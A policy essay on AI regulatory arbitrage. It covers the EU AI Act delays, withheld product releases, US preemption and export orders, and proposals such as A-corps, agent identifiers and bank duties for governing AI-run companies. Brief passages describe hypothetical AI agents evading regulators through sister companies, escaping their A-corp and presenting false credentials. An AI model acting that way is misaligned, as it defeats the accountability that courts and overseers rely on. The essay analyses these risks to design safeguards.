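On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved amendments that postponed much of the AI Act. The new dates appear in the Council's statement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

| Rule | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
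| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable labels, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

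The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### Relocation and threats to leave

There is little sign that AI companies are relocating in response to unequal rules, although this is the response people fear most. In their article on the politics of AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that light American rules may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States, but they name no company that has done so. Manus, an agent developer, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025. Press reports linked that move mainly to American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how companies respond to safety rules.

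Relocating wouldn't free a developer from the AI Act anyway, as long as it kept selling in the EU.

A threat to leave the market is more serious. In May 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply. Within days he said it had no plans to go, and OpenAI stayed. Although the threat came from the most prominent company in the industry, the final law still included duties for general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

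### Products withheld from Europe

Companies withhold products from a market much more often than they leave it, because they can withhold one product at a time and reverse the decision later. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

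There were 68 delays or non-releases across the two markets, and GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although its data end before regulators could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the text of the law can't fully explain why they got products at different times. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government can sometimes get products sooner by explaining a rule, without weakening it.

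The delays have rarely kept Europeans from using the best model. GovAI found one exception, Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while the model was ranked highest. Developers could use it through its API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed no public release in either market.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would delay Siri AI in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for very large platforms. Apple said regulators would make it give rival assistants deep access to users' phones without essential protections. It had proposed an intermediary program that would give rivals safer access, phased in over 18 months. A European Commission spokesman, quoted by Newsday, replied that nothing in the law prevents Apple from introducing new products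 and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only".

Both accounts can be partly true. Apple still plans to offer the new Siri on Mac computers in the EU, which suggests that it is responding to the rules for phones and tablets. But the law allowed Apple to launch the product if it gave rivals access, and Apple chose to withhold it instead. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the company is usually the main source of information about its reasons. GovAI's attributions have the same weakness because they rely on public sources.

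#### Two delays that privacy regulators caused

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Its concerns included the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making most of the changes the authority had asked for, including adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

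In June 2024 Meta announced that it couldn't bring upgrades to its Llama models to Europe for the time being. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta blamed requests from the Irish data protection authority, which it said had hindered training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

### Complying everywhere

Some companies follow the strictest market's rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs too much. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

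AI developers do this to some extent with privacy law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that their policies still use the terminology of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The policies barely reflected the AI Act, which was very new at the time, and only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly. Policy wording is weak evidence of conduct, since a developer can copy European terms without changing how it handles data.

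The clearest case of a rule affecting people it did not cover came from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It evidently had no quick way to separate American customers from foreign ones.

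### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU's delay is the most obvious loosening of an AI rule so far. The Council's statement presents it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and traces it to reports on Europe's economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the more practical reason that companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes a study that calls the changes a "partial retreat".

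Threats to leave are a poor explanation for which rules the EU chose to postpone. Companies mostly cited privacy and competition rules as their reason for staying away, but the June amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had not kept any model out of Europe as far as GovAI could tell. However, the tax models predict that governments will sometimes make concessions before anyone moves, and worries about competitiveness include where companies will invest. A companion proposal from November 2025 would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, which matches the companies' complaints better.

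The missing standards are reason enough for some delay, but they don't explain why legislators set fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

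Newer proposals in Congress offer something in return for overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

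Overriding state laws without replacing them would leave the whole country with the weakest rule. A federal standard with real duties would be closer to the national minimum that William Cary wanted for company law, which no state could undercut.

#### Lobbying, ideology and China

Threats to leave the country have played little part in the American debate. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters of the ten-year ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments when they advised the government on its AI plan. Such rivalry could lead a government to loosen its rules even if no company could move, because the government wants to help the companies it already has. The rivalry can therefore meet the second test of a race to the bottom even when the first is not met.

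The influence of lobbying is harder to separate from that of rivalry with China, because companies cite that rivalry when they lobby. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group. This shows that companies have good access to legislators, but not how many votes they changed. Ideology also matters. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's AI safety measures within days of taking office in January 2025, which looks more like a settled view than a reaction to any company's threat.

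Some governments advertise light rules to attract investment. Lancieri and colleagues read Trump's order as such a signal, and Britain called its 2023 policy paper "a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Supporters of Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies warn that the business will go offshore without it. But no study cited here has measured whether companies came because of the rules.

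### Governments that tightened

California has more to lose than any other state if AI developers leave, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Yet in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, it passed a law requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In a simple race to the bottom, California would have avoided such a law, but developers can't easily replace the state's engineers and investors. New York passed its own law on the largest models in December 2025.

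China issued *Implementation Opinions* on intelligent agents in 2026. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares them with twelve other documents on AI in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). All use similar words, such as "oversight" and "accountability", but for different purposes. Backer associates the EU's approach with fundamental rights, Singapore's with market integrity and China's with modernisation under the party-state. The full title of China's document includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development", so the document is meant to promote agents as well as restrict them. It shows that rivalry with the United States hasn't led China to leave agents unregulated.

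The order against Anthropic stands out because it came from an administration that opposes AI regulation. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted organisations at first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

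The American government accepted that risk, so rivalry with China doesn't always push towards lighter rules. It can also be a reason to restrict models that could help an enemy attack computer networks. But the government made these decisions company by company. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government completed a "voluntary" framework for the most advanced models in early August and declined to publish it. An unpublished framework is a poor basis for a common standard, because other governments can't tell what they would be matching.

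The episode also shows how much power a government has over developers in its territory. Anthropic's customers abroad could not keep access to the models by appealing to their own countries' laws. GovAI concludes that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri and colleagues model AI regulation as a game in several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade the rule. If they evade it, the government can either tolerate this or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company can still leave the market at the end. When many governments play at once, four outcomes are possible:

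- Countries keep separate rules and tolerate some arbitrage. This can work well if complying with each set is cheap.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers.
- One large market sets the rule for everyone through the Brussels effect.
- Countries insist on their own systems whatever the cost, and companies must build separate products or abandon markets.

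They expect something close to the last, which they call strategic fragmentation. Countries would set their own policies in areas such as computing power and training data, and cooperate where both sides benefit. They think global harmonisation and a Brussels effect from the AI Act are both unlikely for now.

Events since then have only partly matched the forecast. The American export order fits it, because a government put its own security ahead of other countries' access. But no public release was delayed in early 2026, which looks more like the first outcome, in which rules differ and products cross borders anyway. The forecast may hold for the few most powerful models but not for ordinary ones, which would include the models behind most shops run by agents.

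### Abiri's argument against deregulating to compete

Abiri attacks the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win a technological race, which the article calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The idea rests on three assumptions:

1. A country that moves faster will keep its lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

Abiri answers the first argument by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops a safety rule may therefore gain only a few months' lead, while the risk remains. In response to the second, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, Abiri warns that unregulated AI would also give adversaries better tools for disinformation and, later, biological weapons.

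The first argument is the strongest, though a few months could matter a lot if AI were speeding up its own development. The second argument relies partly on research into environmental regulation, where companies had years to redesign their products. It is also hard to reconcile with the delays GovAI attributes to privacy law, although those were mostly short or temporary.

If Abiri is right, governments may not be in a race to the bottom. In the tax models, each government gains by cutting its rate whatever the others do, so only a joint agreement can help. Abiri argues that deregulation doesn't benefit even the country that does it. Such a country could stop deregulating on its own, and persuading it to do so would matter more than a treaty. An agreement is still necessary where a rule protects people everywhere but makes the country that adopts it lose business.

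### Shopping for a regulator inside the EU

Companies can still forum shop when the same law applies everywhere if they can choose who enforces it. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually leads cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have their main European establishment in Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues assert that these companies have captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement.

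That complaint goes too far, since the same regulator's requests led Meta to pause its AI training in 2024, but it has some merit. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, the board on which they all sit required a reassessment, and in 2021 the fine rose to €225 million. The shared rules provided a way to correct a lenient regulator, though it was slow.

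When Italy acted against OpenAI in 2023, the company had no European establishment, so any national authority could do the same. In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland became its lead regulator. OpenAI may have chosen Dublin for its workforce or low taxes rather than its regulator, but either way the move changed who leads enforcement.

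The AI Act could create similar choices through its sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Every member state must make one available. Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that governments set up sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses, and warns of "sandbox arbitrage" if national regulators interpret the Act differently. For example, a company could test its hiring software in whichever country had the least strict standard of fairness.

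A company would gain less from an EU sandbox than it might in Delaware, whose draft sandbox waives some rules. The EU's sandboxes can't relax the law, and a company that completes one gets no presumption that its product complies. Ahern therefore also worries that companies won't bother to apply. The article recommends common guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate. The postponement to August 2027 gives them another year to issue it.

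### Downloadable models

All these responses rely on the developer keeping control of its model. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model without the developer's help.

This weakens any rule that applies to the developer. Customers used two of Anthropic's models through its own service, so Anthropic could switch them off on the day it received the order. A developer that had published the weights could have stopped offering the download but could not have deleted copies on other people's machines. Users can also train a downloaded model further and remove its safeguards.

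Withholding a product also works badly. Meta's September 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The licence could deter a large European firm with lawyers, but it couldn't stop an individual in Berlin from getting a copy.

When a model published in one country can be used in others, the most lenient country's rules matter more than the average country's. If nine countries require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and a tenth doesn't, a capable model published in the tenth is available in all ten. Developers in the other nine don't have to move for this to happen, because businesses that use agents can choose the model from the tenth country, perhaps without knowing which rules its developer followed.

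Rules that attach to customers or hosts are harder to avoid. The phone-charger shop has to sell safe chargers whether its agent runs on a rented model or a downloaded one. The largest downloadable models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from a data centre. The government of the country where the data centre is located can regulate the company that runs it.

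## Proposals for common rules on AI agents

A government can regulate the data centres on its own territory, but an AI agent can rent computing power in another country and run a company registered in a third. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that many governments could share. Most would tie each agent to a person or company that a court can reach, and would deny any agent without such a tie access to banks, customers or computing power. No international agreement had put any of these proposals into force by December 2026.

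### A human with real control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that a human should control every AI system. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) summarises the scenario that worries them, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

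Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Applying this rule to companies that operate in a jurisdiction but were formed elsewhere would override the internal affairs doctrine by letting Texas, for example, demand a responsible human from a Marshall Islands company that trades in Texas. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed elsewhere. LoPucki's survey suggests that governments have more power to do this than they use.

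*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies pose less of a risk because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. But Texas cannot dissolve a company created by the Marshall Islands. It could bar the company from doing business there and seize its local assets, but the sister companies would keep operating. If one person were legally responsible for all of them, a single prosecution could affect the whole group.

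But that person may not understand what the agent is doing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a problem because regulation assumes a responsible person can foresee and control risks. One company trains the model behind an agent, another adapts it and a third uses it, and each may keep what it knows about the risks confidential. Reed and colleagues would leave the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, but give its suppliers duties based on how much they know and control. Hoel and Aguirre would similarly make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, so that courts could find out why an agent acted as it did.

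California already has a simpler rule. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

### Identifiers for agents

Naming a human supervisor for each agent does little to help a victim who cannot tell which agent caused the harm. Hoel and Aguirre therefore propose a national registry that gives each agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, and links it to its supervisor.

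In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, because two copies of the same model may be working for different people under different instructions. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. A bank could ask for the identifier before accepting an agent's instructions. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an agent can do a lot of harm, for example by moving money or contacting people.

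*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) would make an agent's permissions depend on who is accountable for it. An agent acting through a company would need an accountable human before it did anything consequential. The proposal would let a program run without any means of stopping it only if its behaviour is completely fixed in advance, which excludes AI agents that make their own plans. Someone can calculate the most harm such a fixed program could do and set aside enough money to cover it.

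### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that tracing an agent to its owner is necessary but not enough. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so punishing the owner often won't change what the agent does. The law also needs something to take away from the agent itself. But an agent may be a shifting group of copies and helpers from several developers, and it is hard to tell where one agent ends and another begins.

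Their answer is a new type of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. The founders register the A-corp and disclose its owners. A later change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Anything signed with the key is legally an act of the A-corp, and the A-corp cannot later disown it.
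3. The manager gives other AIs tokens, which are digital permissions with limits on what each AI may do.
4. A national registry publishes the information needed to check signatures and limits. A bank or supplier can check them in a fraction of a second.

In the phone-charger shop, for example, one AI might have a token that only lets it answer customers, while another could order up to $10,000 of stock. If the second AI tried to place a $15,000 order, the supplier's check would fail. (Two orders of $7,500 would pass unless the registry also kept a running total.)

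The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. Having to pay court-ordered damages would therefore make those goals harder to reach, whatever they are. This gives the AI manager a reason to obey the law and to be careful about who gets a token. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose token holders badly to run out of money. They also expect a copy that escapes from its A-corp to struggle, because a seller of computing power would rather deal with a customer it can sue.

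The argument about incentives is plausible, but the last two predictions are weaker. A badly run company can hurt many people before it goes bankrupt, and one that breaks the law profitably may not go bankrupt at all. A seller paid in advance in cryptocurrency has little reason to care whether it can sue the buyer.

Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs that act in public to do so through a registered A-corp. They don't rely on businesses to adopt A-corps voluntarily, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and a deceptive agent could present false ones.

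#### Which registers to trust

A country with a national registry would still have to decide how to treat A-corps registered abroad. If every country accepted every other country's register, founders who wanted to hide could register wherever the checks were weakest.

Arbel and colleagues model their registry on the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and that system suggests a possible solution. Web browsers accept a certificate only if it traces back to an authority on their list. In 2011, after hackers used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates, browser makers removed it from their lists, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Governments could keep a similar list of A-corp registers and remove any that stopped checking owners. A removed register would lose the recognition its customers pay for.

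#### Owning a company or controlling it

The A-corp would legalise much of what Hoel and Aguirre want to prevent. Both proposals require an identifiable human, but the A-corp's human owns the company and can leave its management to AIs, while Hoel and Aguirre want a human who controls it. One of their concerns, described in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026), is that an AI running a company would acquire the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

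Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would separate ownership from responsibility. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional, but a human would still have to answer for the company's debts. Governments could probably agree more easily on requiring someone to be liable than on how closely that person must supervise the agent.

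### Duties on banks and cloud providers

An agent can ignore a registry more easily than it can do business without a bank or a computer. Hoel and Aguirre suggest updating the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering standards so that AI-run companies without a responsible human lose access to banks.

Under the present standard, a bank must look for the human who ultimately owns a company, then for anyone who controls it by other means. If it finds nobody, it records the company's senior manager instead. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) asks how this search would work for a company that an AI had set up and controlled on its own. The bank would find no human to record at any step. A revised standard could require the bank to refuse such a company an account.

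The bank would also have to keep checking. In Bayern's method, a human owner forms the company and only later resigns, so a check on the first day would find nothing wrong. On 2 December 2026 the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority published guidelines on monitoring existing customers. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that the guidelines stress keeping track of who owns those customers. They are not about AI, but they address the weakness of checking only at the start.

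The task force's reviews and grey list would press havens to adopt a change to the global standard. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, warns that secrecy havens that need money might let agents form companies directly, and that foreign authorities might never find out. The threat of being grey-listed would discourage this. However, the shell-company experiments suggest that some banks and company sellers would ignore the new rule, as they ignore existing ones.

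Cloud companies have fewer duties of this kind. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that these companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising it. Egan and Heim's scheme and the proposed reporting duty were aimed at developers of powerful models. An agent running a shop needs far less computing power, so cloud companies would have to identify their small customers too in order to find it. Checking a standard identifier would be cheaper than investigating each customer from scratch.

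### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body should certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's laws on AI met a common standard and whether the government enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

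Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023. Between those dates, even well-run Mexican airlines could not add US routes, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator.

The import ban would be much harder to enforce than the aviation rule. An inspector can see where a plane comes from, but a charger designed with the help of an uncertified agent looks like any other charger. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on an import ban on goods made with CFCs for a similar reason. The export ban on chips is more promising because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But it would take time to work, because an uncertified country could keep using the chips it already had.

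Certification also has an advantage over the other proposals because it covers the developer's country. Unlike a rule about company owners, it could put pressure on a government that lets developers publish dangerous models without testing them.

| Proposal | What the rule attaches to | Who enforces it | What outsiders lose | How anyone finds breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with real control | Companies formed or operating in a country | Company registrars and courts | Permission to do business there | Checks on the named person |
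| Agent identifiers | Each running agent | Banks, websites and others that require one | Access to those services | The identifier is missing or invalid |
| A-corp | What an agent does in public | Courts, banks and trading partners | Contracts and property rights that courts recognise | Signatures fail the registry check |
| Money-laundering standard | Bank accounts | Banks and their regulators | Bank accounts; for havens, cheap payments | Customer checks and reviews by other countries |
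| Cloud duties | Rented computing power | Cloud companies and their regulators | Computing power | Customer checks and usage records |
| Certified countries | A country's AI rules | Customs and export officials | Some exports and access to chips | Audits by an international body |

### What governments have agreed so far

These penalties are only proposals so far. The main treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, but other countries can join the convention, and the United States has signed it. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply it to public authorities but have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. They report to each other on what they have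 done. A country that stays out loses no trade or money, and the convention sets no rules on who may run a company.

The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting is less well known but closer to the subject. According to a note by Reed and colleagues, it makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions, unless the other party knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, the owner of the charger shop couldn't disown an order just because an agent placed it. But countries don't have to adopt a model law, and this one doesn't help find an owner who is hiding.

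*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors might find breaches, but the accord does not cover businesses that use the developers' agents. Although the commitments are voluntary, a developer might hesitate to refuse a government that had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier.

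Talks between the United States and China have produced even fewer enforceable commitments. According to Axios, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The incident channel could eventually help officials trace an agent that caused harm across borders, if both governments chose to use it that way.

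### Objections and replies

#### Paid figureheads

Hoel and Aguirre concede they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. A nominee with 4,000 directorships, like the busiest in LoPucki's account, could give each company only half an hour in a 2,000-hour working year, which is too little for real control.

A government could limit how many companies one person may answer for. Irish law already generally caps a person at 25 directorships. Under that limit, 4,000 companies would need 160 figureheads instead of one, which would cost more, and any of the 160 might talk to the police. Officials could also ask each responsible person to show that they can read the agent's records and shut the agent down. A poor figurehead still could not pay a large claim, so these rules would work better alongside a minimum-capital requirement.

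#### The privacy cost of registries

A registry that ties every agent to a person could reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. If someone's personal agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could work out that the same person had contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a trade union.

One compromise would work like a licence plate. Anyone can read a plate, but in most places only the police and a few others can look up the owner. An agent could prove that it was registered without revealing its owner's name, and it could use a different identifier with each website. A court could order the registry to name the owner if the agent caused harm.

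Secrecy also has drawbacks. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 the organisation's Czech colleagues used a public register in Slovakia to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. They might never have discovered this if only the police could have searched the register. The EU now aims to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, but progress has been slow. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had missed deadlines for the access rules or failed to report their changes. For AI-run companies, it may make sense to publish the owners of businesses while keeping the owners of personal agents confidential.

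#### Downloaded models on private hardware

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no developer or cloud company to check them. Nothing forces them to register the agent, and they can remove any identifier built into the software.

The best reply comes from Arbel and colleagues' point about resources. An agent running a business still has to buy stock, receive payments and find customers, and the people it deals with can ask for its credentials. This reply works well for the charger shop. It is weaker for an agent that trades only in cryptocurrency, and it fails for one that breaks into computers, because that agent doesn't need its victims to agree to anything. Company registration rules are unsuited to preventing that kind of harm.

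#### Refusal by a large power

The United States could refuse a common rule on AI-run companies, as it did with bank reporting and parts of the minimum tax, and few countries could realistically cut economic ties with it. Its refusal would most weaken the proposals that depend on sanctions against outsiders, especially the certification of whole countries. A chip ban would also accomplish little without American participation.

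Other countries could still apply their own rules to American companies that sell to their residents. A company formed in Delaware would have to name a responsible human to trade in France, whether or not Delaware required one. This would protect French customers without American consent, but not customers in countries whose markets are too small to matter to the company. It also risks American retaliation.

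#### The value of experiments

Nobody yet knows how best to regulate a company run by an AI agent. A treaty signed now might require daily human supervision that turns out to be useless, or approve the A-corp before anyone has seen one fail. Treaties are hard to amend, whereas Delaware's sandbox would expire automatically. If Delaware and Argentina try different liability rules, other jurisdictions can copy whichever works better.

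Letting jurisdictions experiment is a good reason to keep the common rules few, but experiments are only fair if the people running them bear the losses. Delaware shouldn't be able to test a weak capital requirement at the expense of restaurants in Ohio. A narrow agreement could require every AI-run company to name a liable person, keep records and have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it does to outsiders. Each jurisdiction could then decide whether such a company needs a board, who may own it and how much of its management to leave to the agent.
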